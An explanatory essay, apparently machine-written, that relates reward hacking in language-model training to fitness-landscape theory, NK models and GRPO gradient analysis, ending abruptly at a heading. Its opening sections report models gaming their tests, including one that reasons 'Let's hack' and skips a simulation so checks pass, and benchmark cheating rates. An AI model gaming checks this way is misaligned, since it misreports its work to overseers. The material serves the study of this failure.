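# Reward Hacking Under Local Search: What Fitness Landscapes Say About Which Parts of a Reward Get Exploited

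## What reward hacking, reward dimensions and landscapes are

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a system in training raises its score in a way that makes its work worse. It can happen because the score is only a proxy for what the designers want. The problem predates language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated boat that sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race. In evolutionary biology, the theory of fitness landscapes describes a similarly limited search, which moves by small steps and keeps whatever improves fitness immediately. If the theory carries over to trained systems, the shape of a reward might help predict which of its parts a system will exploit.

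### A coding model and its tests

In 2025 OpenAI researchers published fragments of the reasoning their models wrote during training, and Rogero reprints several. In one, which ends with "Let's hack," the model is working on a program that keeps timing out. The model writes that the tests only call the main routine and check what it returns, so the program can skip the simulation on empty input and report success immediately.

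The *policy* is the language model, or more exactly the trained system's rule for choosing outputs. The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises, here for passing the tests. The *true value* is what the proxy reward stands in for and the designers actually want, here a program that does its job on any input. *Reward hacking* is a change that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true value, such as replacing a slow program that runs the simulation with a quick one that doesn't. Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2022) formalized the idea as a condition on pairs of reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, but the informal definition is enough to begin with.

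A *reward dimension* is one feature of behaviour on which the proxy reward depends, such as length, correctness or naming a listed item. Designers do not always know which dimensions their reward has. OpenAI once built a reward model (a model whose output serves as the score) to favour a "Nerdy" persona. As Rogero retells the company's account, outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures scored higher than similar outputs without them. The trained models learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their outputs to tune new models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively. Adding the word "goblin" is much easier than writing in a convincingly nerdy manner.

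Designers also choose how the dimensions combine. An *additive reward* is a weighted sum of separately scored parts, such as one point for each test passed. A *conjunctive reward* gives credit for a group of criteria only when all of them are met, so a program that fails one test gets no credit. A *holistic reward* is one score for the whole output, with no separately scored parts, such as a judge model's grade from one to ten for a program. Designers can instead give the judge a *rubric*, a checklist of scoring criteria, and either add up the criteria met or require all of them.

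Current models often hack their tests when they get the chance. Among the 2026 findings that Rogero collects, the evaluator METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The coding-tool company Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, retrieved a known answer instead of deriving one. The research group Transluce also found cheating in transcripts of real coding sessions, and in nearly 2% of them it was flagrant or highly consequential. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. These counts use a looser definition than the one above, because a retrieved fix may still repair the software even though it makes the test unreliable as a measure of skill.

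### Landscapes, local search and epistasis

A *landscape* consists of a set of options, a rule for which options are one step apart, and a score for each option. The idea goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) examines his 1932 congress paper in detail. Wright's options were combinations of gene variants. One diagram in Wright's paper showed 32 combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. Wright expected a realistic landscape to have an enormous number of peaks, and wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". Higher peaks might exist, but selection alone would not cross the valleys to reach them.

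Kauffman and Levin (1987) turned this into a theory of search in *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*. Each option has neighbours that differ from it by one mutation, and an *adaptive walk* moves to a neighbour only if its score is higher. The walk stops at a *local peak*, an option that no single change improves. Adaptive walks are a strict form of *local search*, which improves the current option by small changes without a view of the whole landscape. Kauffman and Levin worked out how many local peaks to expect, how long walks last and how many peaks a walk can reach from a given starting point, in the baseline case where neighbours' scores are unrelated. They also found that in a wide class of systems, the scores of the reachable peaks fall towards the landscape's average as the options grow more complex, so a walk can end on a peak that scores hardly better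 than an option picked at random.

A landscape has more local peaks when choices interact, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other choices already made. Biologists call this interaction *epistasis*. Suppose a program fails a test because it stores dates as text. The honest repair requires changing both the routine that writes dates and the routine that reads them. Changing only one breaks the program and makes more tests fail, but changing both makes every test pass. This is *sign epistasis*, in which other choices determine whether a change helps or harms. A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never carry out this repair. It can add a line that detects the failing test and prints the expected answer, because that single change raises the score. *Ruggedness* is the extent to which such interactions split a landscape into many local peaks.

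Whether a landscape has a valley depends on which steps the search can take. If the search may make two edits at a time, the valley in the example disappears. A training update to a language model shifts the probabilities of many programs together rather than editing one program, and a single sampled program may contain both halves of the repair. So a valley between two programs is not necessarily a valley for the policy that generates them.

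Pigliucci also objects to the metaphor itself, because Wright drew the landscape as a two-dimensional contour map when, by his own conservative figures, a faithful one would need about 9,000 dimensions. Later theorists have proposed that the extra dimensions may offer ways around a valley that looks impassable on paper, so a drawing of two hills with a dip between them is not evidence that a search will get stuck. Kauffman and Levin's definitions avoid this problem because they need only a list of neighbours and their scores.

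### What "local" can mean

Local search describes an optimiser. People also call rewards local, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In the literature on fitness landscapes, a part of the score is local if it depends on few choices. The standard example is the NK model, which Kauffman developed after his work with Levin. The score for N choices is made up of N contributions, each of which depends on one choice and K others, so the choices interact more when K is larger.

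In work on rubrics, a local reward scores a single criterion. Local rewards have a particular weakness that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls linguistic reward hacking, in which the policy produces answers that satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but violate its intended meaning. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to mention a particular side effect, an answer might meet it by mentioning the side effect and then wrongly dismissing it.

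A reward can also be local in time, meaning that it scores a single step. When the only other reward comes at the end of a long task, designers sometimes add signals of progress at each step, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats as a form of reward shaping.

A reward can have one of these properties without the others. "The program compiles" is one criterion, but it depends on very many choices because an error in any line can make it fail. A score for the twelfth line of a proof covers one step but may depend on all eleven lines before it. Whether the final answer is a particular number can depend on a single word choice, even though the reward for it arrives only at the end. A finding about step-by-step rewards is therefore not evidence about rubrics unless someone shows that the choices interact in the same way in both. The optimiser is also independent of these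 properties, because the same local search can climb a judge's single grade or a sum of twenty criteria.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis that connects landscapes with reward hacking makes three claims.

1. Holistic rewards are more rugged than additive ones.
2. Ruggedness makes a policy likelier to take shortcuts.
3. Landscape statistics taken before training reveal the risk.

As in the date example, if real improvement needs several changes at once and a shortcut needs only one, a search that takes small steps will find the shortcut. Rewarding each half of the date repair separately would remove the valley, and with it much of the shortcut's advantage.

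None of this follows from the definitions, so someone has to measure the interactions. A judge that returns one grade may respond to length, tone and correctness almost independently, which would make its holistic score effectively additive. A sum of criteria can be rugged if each criterion, like the one about compiling, depends on many choices.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) supports distrusting single scores because they lose information. It argues that training pipelines compress many human aims into one low-dimensional signal, so different behaviours receive the same score. For example, a valid proof may score the same as a fabricated one. Surface features such as verbosity still affect the score, and a policy can increase them more easily than it can improve its reasoning. This argument does not depend on ruggedness and would also apply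 to a perfectly smooth reward. A reward that only counted words would have no valleys, and a policy could hack it from the first step of training.

Splitting the reward also has a drawback. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. If this also holds for rubric criteria, breaking a holistic score into twenty parts removes some valleys but creates as many as twenty new targets. Landscape theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

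Ruggedness might even protect against reward hacking, because a landscape that stops a walk early stops the climb towards bad outputs as well as good ones. Whether ruggedness raises the risk depends on whether the shortcuts lie within a step or two of the untrained policy's usual behaviour or across a valley from it. The example with the dates worked because the shortcut was one step away.

A simple alternative to landscape statistics for predicting hacking is the *base rate*, which is how often the policy shows a behaviour before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy produces, so it can reinforce a trick that appears in one answer out of ten much sooner than one that appears in one out of a million. A ruggedness statistic is useful for prediction only if it improves on the base rate in forecasting which dimensions a policy will hack or the *onset*, the training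 step at which hacking appears in at least half of the sampled outputs.

### Two literatures with little contact

The argument combines research on reward hacking with research on fitness landscapes, and no published study appears to use the NK model to test reward hacking directly in trained models. Studies that apply learned systems to NK landscapes treat the landscape as a search problem for the system to solve. In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026), a language model receives a table of how often changes of various sizes improved the score, and uses it to write a small program that guides an evolutionary search over 50 binary choices. *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution* (2025) trains a policy to search randomly generated NK landscapes. In both studies, the search optimizes the true value directly, so there is no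 gap between proxy and true value to exploit.

The closest thing to a test comes from management research. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) adapted the NK model to a firm with 24 yes-or-no decisions and up to eight goals, where each decision affects every goal. In each period, the simulated firm flips one decision at random and keeps the change only if it improves some goal and harms none. With one goal and no interaction between decisions, performance rose from about 0.5 to about 0.66. With two goals it reached about 0.58, and with eight it stayed at its starting level because almost every change harmed some goal.

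Ethiraj and Levinthal then had the firm pursue a single goal but still judged it by its average across all the goals, which is close to training on a proxy. This firm reached a higher average than one that tried to respect every goal at once, though the gain shrank as the number of ignored goals grew. When the goals conflicted, pursuing one hurt the others, and switching goals from time to time worked better.

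So a partial proxy can help as long as the goals it leaves out don't conflict with it. It is doubtful how far this applies to language models, for two reasons. First, the search freezes at eight goals because any one goal can block a change, and Ethiraj and Levinthal accept that much of their result would fail if managers could combine the goals into one number, as a training reward normally does. Second, their proxy is one of the terms averaged to get the true value, so every gain on it counts towards that value, whereas a gain on unit tests or a judge's grade need not.

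Biologists already have a better tool in paired NK landscapes. *Evolving generalists via dynamic sculpting of rugged landscapes* (2019) constructs these pairs for two environments, with one setting for how many fitness contributions carry over between them and another for the epistasis within each, which controls ruggedness. An experimenter could use one landscape as the proxy reward and the other as the true value, raise the ruggedness while holding their match fixed, and count how often a walk up the proxy ends at a lower true value than it started with.

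## How interactions between choices make a landscape rugged

The date repair needed two changes at once because two routines had to agree on a format. Kauffman's NK model generates landscapes in which every choice interacts with a fixed number of others. Theorists can raise that number and work out how the peaks and the walks that climb them change. The landscapes are random, so the results describe the average effect of interaction, and a particular reward may behave differently.

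### The NK model and a small example

An option in the NK model is a string of N choices, x₁ to x_N, each of which is either 0 or 1, and a step changes one of them. The score is the average of N contributions, one per choice:

F(x) = (1/N) Σ fᵢ(xᵢ and K other choices)

K can be any whole number from 0 to N − 1. Each contribution fᵢ is a lookup table with an entry for every setting of the K + 1 choices on which it depends. The modeller fills its 2^(K+1) entries with independent random numbers, often uniform ones, for which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With N = 20 and K = 2, 160 random numbers fix the scores of about a million options. Changing one choice replaces only the contributions that depend on it, which on average are K + 1 of the N, so neighbours have similar scores when K is small. (Some later papers count xᵢ itself, so that their K = 1 is Kauffman's K = 0.)

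Buzas and Dinitz, in *An analysis of NK landscapes*, use a case small enough to write out, with N = 3 and K = 1. The contribution f₁ depends on x₁ and x₂, f₂ depends on x₂ and x₃, and f₃ depends on x₃ and x₁. Each has four entries. With one possible set of twelve random numbers, the eight scores come out like this:

| x₁x₂x₃ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | F | Better neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.467 | 001 |
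| 001 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.600 | none |
| 010 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.233 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.433 | 001, 111 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.367 | 000, 101, 110 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.567 | 001, 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.800 | none |

The landscape has two local peaks, 001 with a score of 0.600 and 111 with a score of 0.800. An adaptive walk that starts at 000 has only one improving step, to 001, and it stops there, two changes away from 111. From 100, any change improves the score, and the outcome depends on which one comes first. The steepest step leads to 101 and then to 111, but a step to 000 leads to 001.

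### No interaction and full interaction

When K = 0, each contribution depends on a single choice, so each choice has a best setting regardless of the others. There is one peak, and every improving step leads towards it. On average, a random starting point has half its choices at their best setting, so a walk takes about N/2 steps.

Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, use the fact that the largest of n independent uniform draws has mean n/(n + 1). This fact gives the mean height of the peak at K = 0, where the best setting of each choice is the larger of two draws and so has mean 2/3. The score averages N such values, so the peak also has mean height 2/3, compared with 1/2 for an option picked at random.

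At the other extreme, K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every choice. Any change replaces all N contributions with fresh random numbers, so the scores of different options are independent. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, use this independence to calculate the expected number of peaks. An option and its N neighbours have N + 1 independent scores from the same distribution, each equally likely to be the highest, so the option is a peak with probability 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N options, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1).

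For N = 10 this gives 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks. Pahujani and Krug's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 6, so nearly all such landscapes have between 80 and 106 peaks.

Wright expected countless peaks. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher replied that in many dimensions an option must beat so many neighbours that hardly any option will be a peak. Pahujani and Krug point out that both were right. By the same two formulas, going from N = 10 to N = 20 lowers the share of options that are peaks from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21, but raises the number of peaks from 93 to about 50,000.

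### Which interactions create peaks

For two choices with settings 0 and 1, the size of the interaction is the effect of changing both minus the sum of the separate effects:

ε = F(11) + F(00) − F(10) − F(01)

An interaction can be large without creating a second peak. Four small landscapes show the possibilities:

| Type of interaction | F(00) | F(10) | F(01) | F(11) | ε | Local peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
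| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Magnitude epistasis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Sign epistasis, one way | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 01 |
| Reciprocal sign epistasis | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 00 and 11 |

In *magnitude epistasis*, one choice affects how much the other helps, but not whether it helps. The example of this type has the largest ε in the table but still only one peak. In the one-way example of sign epistasis, changing the first choice from 0 to 1 helps if the second is 0 and harms if the second is 1. Changing the second from 0 to 1 always helps, so the walk may have to undo a step but can't get stuck below the top. In *reciprocal sign epistasis*, each choice determines whether changing the other helps or harms. Starting from 00, either change alone lowers the score, but making both raises it. The date repair has this form.

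If the four scores are independent random numbers, the option that differs from the highest-scoring one in both choices is equally likely to rank second, third or last. The landscape has reciprocal sign epistasis if that option ranks second, one-way sign epistasis if it ranks third, and no sign epistasis if it ranks last. So a third of random two-choice landscapes have reciprocal sign epistasis, and therefore two peaks.

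A landscape of any size can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere. The reason resembles the choice of a mountain pass:

1. Take two peaks, assume that no two options have equal scores, and consider all routes between the peaks that change one choice at a time. Pick the route whose lowest point is as high as possible, and call that lowest point v.
2. The options just before and just after v on the route both score higher than v. Each differs from v in one choice, so there are two choices, i and j, that each improve on v when changed alone.
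3. Now change both i and j. If the result scored higher than v, the route could pass through it instead of v and would have a higher low point. But no route does, so the result must score lower than v.
4. Each single change therefore beats both v and the double change. This is reciprocal sign epistasis between i and j.

The reverse does not hold. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, explain that the pattern may appear only under certain settings of the other choices. Changing a third choice between the changes to i and j can then open a way across. This is how the extra dimensions in Pigliucci's account can let a walk go around a valley. A walk has no way around if two choices show the same reciprocal pattern under every setting of the rest. The first two choices in the N = 3 example are such a pair because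 they score better when they match, whether x₃ is 0 or 1, so no adaptive walk can start with both at 0 and end with both at 1.

Hwang and colleagues prove that large NK landscapes almost always contain such a pair if K is fixed at 1 or more and no choice takes part in a disproportionate share of the interactions. When a landscape contains one, no rising path leads from any option to its exact opposite. However, the landscape sometimes has to be enormous before such a pair becomes likely. For larger K, the blocking pairs are so rare that earlier simulations contained hardly any, and the best peak seemed to become easier to reach as N grew.

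A case from virology shows that a path blocked by a valley on a proxy's landscape may be open on the landscape of the true value. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 strain from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. Those mutations could arise one at a time in about 1.3 trillion orders, and none of these orders strengthens the protein's binding to human cells at every step. Omicron still evolved, and the study's explanation is that the variant spread because it evaded immunity, so binding strength was the wrong proxy for fitness.

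### How long walks last and how high they end

Nowak and Krug compared adaptive walks that differ in how they choose among improving steps. A random-step walk picks each with equal probability, a steepest walk takes the largest improvement, and a reluctant walk takes the smallest.

On a landscape with full interaction, random-step and steepest walks are very short. The average random-step walk lasts about ln N steps, which is between four and five for N = 100, compared with 50 steps when there is no interaction. The average steepest walk lasts only e − 1, or about 1.72 steps, however large N is. Half of these walks stop after one step and a third after two, because the first step goes to the best of N random scores and few of the new neighbours can beat that. But a reluctant walk climbs through the ranks slowly and takes about N/2 steps.

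All of the walks end at options that rank very high. For N = 100, a steepest walk ends on average above 99.6% of all options, and a random-step walk above 99.4%. A typical local peak ranks above 99% of options, so both kinds of walk find better peaks than choosing a peak at random would.

But a high-ranking option can still have a poor score. With full interaction, every option's score is the average of N independent random numbers, and such averages crowd around 1/2 as N grows. A peak is the best of N + 1 of these averages, so its average height is about 0.64 for N = 10, 0.57 for N = 100 and 0.53 for N = 1,000. This explains why Kauffman and Levin found that walks on complex landscapes can end barely above the average, even at an option that outranks nearly all the others. For large K, the margin by which a typical peak exceeds the average shrinks in proportion to √(ln K / K), according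 to results that Nowak and Krug cite. Peaks therefore get lower because K grows along with N, and adding choices while K stays fixed doesn't lower them in this way.

A small amount of interaction instead raises the height at which walks end. In simulations with N = 256, Nowak and Krug found that this height rises with K at first, peaks at a fairly low K and then declines. To see why it rises at first, suppose K = 1 and the choices interact only in separate pairs, with uniform contributions. Each pair has four settings, while a choice alone has two, so the best setting is better, averaging 0.71 against 0.67 at K = 0. Some walks get stuck at the wrong setting of a pair, but not often enough to cancel the gain. Random-step walks end at 0.69 on average and steepest walks at 0.70.

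Taking the steepest step isn't always best either. When Nowak and Krug assigned each choice random partners, random-step walks ended higher than steepest ones over a range of intermediate K, and reluctant walks ended highest of all. The reluctant walks were also extremely long. They took several times N steps, so an average choice changed back and forth several times before the walk stopped.

### Blocks, neighbours and random partners

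K sets how many other choices each choice interacts with, but not which ones. Three patterns are common in the literature. In the *block* pattern, the choices are divided into separate groups of K + 1, and each choice interacts with all the others in its group and none outside it. In the *neighbour* pattern, the choices are arranged in a ring, and each contribution depends on K + 1 consecutive choices. In the *random* pattern, each contribution depends on its own choice and K others picked at random.

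Peak counts and walks differ depending on whether choices interact with neighbours or with random partners, although Kauffman thought this barely affected the length of walks. The difference could easily go unnoticed because the correlation between the scores of nearby options, a standard measure of ruggedness, is identical for all these patterns at a given N and K.

Blocks allow exact answers. Each block is a small landscape with full interaction, and changes in one block have no effect on the others. A block of K + 1 choices has 2^(K+1)/(K + 2) peaks on average. An option is a peak of the whole landscape when every block is at a peak of its own, so the averages multiply, and the expected total is

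2^N / (K + 2)^(N/(K+1))

With N = 12, this gives 1 peak at K = 0, about 6 at K = 1, 16 at K = 2, 84 at K = 5 and 315 at K = 11.

These totals can badly overstate how hard a landscape is to search. For example, suppose 120 choices form 60 separate pairs. The formula gives about 31 million peaks, but anyone who knows the pairs can find the highest one in 240 trials by trying the four settings of each pair. A steepest walk does well even without this information. It settles each pair independently and reaches the pair's best setting 11 times out of 12. It gets all 60 pairs right in only about one run in 185, but its final score averages 0.70, compared with a best possible score of 0.71. Most of the 31 million peaks differ from better ones in only a few pairs, and a walk that gets stuck on one loses little score.

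Nowak and Krug show that the lengths of walks also add up across blocks, so the average length of a walk equals the number of blocks times the average length within one block. When K is fixed, doubling N therefore doubles the average length. In their simulations, the length is also nearly proportional to N for the other patterns.

At the same N and K, blocks produce the most peaks, and for large K neighbours produce more than random partners. Hwang and colleagues calculate that when K is very large, the block and neighbour patterns have roughly (K + 1)^(N/(K+1)) times as many peaks as the random pattern. The formula becomes accurate only slowly as K grows, and the gap is narrower at the values of K that simulations can handle. Nowak and Krug found that, for every kind of walk and every K between the extremes, walks were longest and ended highest with random partners, and were shortest and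 ended lowest with blocks. The peaks were also far more crowded in blocks. For intermediate K, the peaks where walks ended had almost 50 times as many other peaks two steps away in the block pattern as in the random pattern.

Surprisingly, the block pattern is the tidiest but also the most rugged. Buzas and Dinitz noticed that, for fixed N and K, landscapes with more distinct interactions tend to have fewer peaks, and their formula for the average size of each effect suggests why. In a block, the same two choices appear together in K + 1 contributions, and their interaction is typically as strong as the effect of either choice alone. When partners are spread out, a pair may appear together in only one contribution, while each choice still affects about K + 1. Each interaction is then weaker relative to the effects of single choices, and less likely to reverse them.

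Interactions can also all involve a few hubs. Hwang and colleagues consider a *star* pattern, in which K central choices affect every contribution and the remaining choices don't interact with one another. For any setting of the hubs, each other choice has one best setting, so there are at most 2^K peaks, however large N is. With K = 3 and 1,000 choices, a star has at most 8 peaks, while the expected number for blocks has 127 digits. The choice of programming language is a hub because every line of the program depends on it.

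K and the number of peaks together don't determine whether a walk can reach the highest peak. In *Accessibility of Modified NK Fitness Landscapes*, Nunns and Riehl (2025) measured the share of options from which at least one rising path leads to that peak. They studied landscapes of up to 20 choices, with 3,000 random landscapes per parameter setting. In one variant, they gave every contribution an ideal setting and subtracted a penalty from the usual random numbers for each departure from it. This generally raised the share, even in landscapes that still had many peaks. The share can overstate how often walks reach the highest peak, because a walk that has a path there may take a different one.

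### Why a single peak may still take too long to reach

A landscape with one peak cannot trap an adaptive walk, but the walk may need far too many steps to reach the peak. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (*When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?*, STACS 2026) study when local search is both certain to find the peak and fast.

Landscapes with no reciprocal sign epistasis have a single peak, and so does every smaller landscape made by fixing some of the choices. In a landscape with N choices, some rising path from any starting point reaches the peak in at most N steps, because it never has to change a choice twice. But a local search may follow a much longer path. One such landscape, the Klee–Minty cube, also has a rising path of 2^N − 1 steps. With 30 choices, a walk could take more than a billion steps to reach a peak that is at most 30 changes away. Researchers have built landscapes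 of this kind where steepest ascent, random steps and many other popular rules fail to find a short path.

Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez therefore look for a class of landscapes on which many rules are provably fast. They call a landscape *conditionally smooth* if its choices can be ordered by dependence so that, once the choices a given choice depends on match the overall optimum, the best setting for that choice also matches it, whatever the remaining choices are. Suppose a program needs a file format, a parser and a parser option. The best parser depends on the format, but once the format is right, one parser is best whatever the option. Once the parser is right too, one option is best, so the choices interact in only one direction. The order may be partial, so choices that don't depend on each other can come in any sequence.

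Every conditionally smooth landscape has a single peak. A short argument shows why random steps find it quickly:

1. Take a wrong choice for which everything it depends on is already right. Correcting it always raises the score.
2. At most N improving steps are available, so a random-step walk picks this correction with probability at least 1/N each time. The average wait is at most N steps.
3. Once the choice is right, changing it back would lower the score, so it stays right.
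4. There are at most N wrong choices to correct, so the walk needs at most N² steps on average.

Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez prove tighter bounds for random steps. They also prove that simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse option, is efficient on these landscapes, as are several methods that change many choices at once. None of the fast rules that only climb passes over an available improvement for too long.

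Steepest ascent lacks this property. It can keep taking larger gains among the later choices while putting off a small but necessary correction to an early one. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez show that a family of landscapes from a 1988 paper by Haken and Luby is conditionally smooth, and that steepest ascent can take 2^n steps on a landscape with 7n choices. With 210 choices, that is over a billion steps, while choosing steps at random takes at most 44,100 on average. Each interaction in these landscapes involves only two choices. If the network of interacting pairs forms a tree, every rising path is short, but steepest ascent can be exponentially slow on networks only slightly more tangled than a tree.

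These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Walks on random NK landscapes are usually short, but they can stop at a local peak that is lower than the highest one. The results still show that the number of peaks does not determine how fast a walk climbs, and that the speed depends on the rule for choosing steps as well as on the landscape.

Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez also give a fast test for conditional smoothness in landscapes made up of single-choice and two-choice terms. Testing the same landscapes for the absence of reciprocal sign epistasis is computationally hard in general. The fast test requires the score as an explicit list of terms, which a judge model's grade doesn't provide. Their remedy for slow rules is to take a random improving step some fraction of the time, which works without such a list. With this change, any rule that only climbs becomes efficient on every conditionally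 smooth landscape. If one step in ten is random, steepest ascent needs on average at most ten times as many steps as the bound for random steps alone.

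## What a small training step does, and which dimension it raises first

A training step slightly shifts the probabilities of many outputs at once, unlike a step of an adaptive walk. So which reward dimension rises first depends on how much reward each behaviour gets and how often the policy already produces it.

### One training step

A common training method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it takes these steps:

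1. The policy writes a group of answers, for example 16.
2. The reward function scores each answer.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes in any one update.

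Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a prompt, and they score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. The policy therefore learns only from score differences among answers it already writes.

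### Pay times variation

The simplest case is a policy that decides on several yes-or-no behaviours independently and shows behaviour i with probability pᵢ. Training adjusts the log-odds of each behaviour, θᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). When θᵢ rises, pᵢ rises at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so by the chain rule the push on behaviour i is

∂E[R]/∂θᵢ = (∂E[R]/∂pᵢ) · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first factor is the behaviour's *reward difference*, which is the average reward with it minus the average reward without it, given how often the policy shows the other behaviours. The second factor is its *variation*, which is the variance of a variable that equals 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Variation is greatest, at 0.25, when the behaviour occurs half the time (p = 0.5), and falls to zero as the behaviour becomes universal or disappears.

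The rule is a special case of a formula for any number of options, given in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). In that formula, the push on an option is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. With two options, this reduces to the difference in their rewards times the variation in which one the policy chooses.

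Some evolutionary algorithms follow nearly the same rule. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) derives one of them, population-based incremental learning, from a general gradient method. The algorithm keeps a probability pᵢ for each yes-or-no feature, draws samples and moves the probabilities towards the better ones. *Sample Reuse via Importance Sampling in Information Geometric Optimization* (2018) gives the update, in which each sample moves pᵢ by a reward-based weight times (xᵢ − pᵢ), where xᵢ is 1 if the sample has the feature and 0 if not. If the weight is the reward itself, the average move is again the feature's average effect on reward times its variation. This algorithm moves the probability by that amount, whereas a plain policy gradient moves the log-odds.

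Suppose a medical answer should mention a certain side effect and judge correctly whether it matters for the patient. Mentioning it is easy, and the policy does so half the time, but it gets the critical judgement right one time in ten. An additive reward could give 0.5 for each, while a conjunctive reward would give 1 only if the answer does both.

| Reward | Behaviour | Probability | Pay | Variation | Push |
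|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Cheap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Additive | Critical | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Conjunctive | Cheap | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Conjunctive | Critical | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

Under the additive reward, a small training step pushes the easier behaviour, the mention, almost three times as hard as the right judgement. Under the conjunctive reward, it pushes the judgement harder, because the mention is rewarded only in the one answer in ten that also has the right judgement.

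When a conjunctive reward depends on independent behaviours, the push on behaviour i is P(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of that behaviour and P is the probability that all of them occur together. The rarest behaviour gets the largest push, but every push shrinks as P does. With ten behaviours that each occur half the time, P is about 0.001 and each push is about 0.0005. Rewarding the average of the ten instead would push each one about 50 times as hard.

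The reversal also depends on what one measures. Under a plain policy gradient, the change in probability is the push multiplied by the variation a second time. With the conjunctive reward, this change is 0.006 for the easy behaviour and 0.004 for the critical one, so the easy behaviour still gains more percentage points at first, even though the critical one grows faster relative to its starting level. Under the evolutionary update, the critical behaviour also gains more percentage points.

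GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales every push from a prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. But *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that when designers add up rewards of different scales, the one with the largest scale can dominate the shared standard deviation, which then shrinks the advantages from the others.

Changing the weights is an obvious remedy for the additive reward. In the example, the critical behaviour would need 2.8 times the weight of the easy one to get an equal push, or about 25 times if its base rate were 1% instead of 10%.

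*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on mathematical reasoning. The reward gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness dipped. In a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

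Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. By the rule, this multiplies the incentive for brevity by the share of answers that are correct, and it increases the incentive for correctness. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.4% of problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. GRPO lowered this to 50.2% with separate rewards and to 53.3% with the conditional length reward. Liu and colleagues' method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, reached 53.1% with separate rewards and 57.7% with the conditional one, but more answers ran over the length limit, 12.3% instead of 0.2%.

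Variation alone does not explain why length came first. Before training, about 86% of that model's AIME answers were too long, so correctness varied more than length on that benchmark. A more likely reason is that brevity is a single habit that earns a point on almost any problem, while correctness requires different changes on different problems. The rule describes behaviours that a policy can increase separately, which excludes correctness.

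Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, drop the assumption of independent behaviours. They consider a pass-or-fail checker that accepts every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. In an idealised version of training with tiny, noise-free steps, the log-odds of hacks against correct answers change at the rate

p(1 − p) · (leakage + hack bias)

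where p is now the share of all answers that the checker accepts. Hack bias is the share of hacks among accepted answers times a measure of how differently the parameters must change to favour hacks or correct answers. It is never negative, and all else being equal it grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can feed itself. Leakage is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. If it is negative and outweighs the bias, the hacks' share shrinks, even though the checker pays the same for both.

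### Planting a keyword

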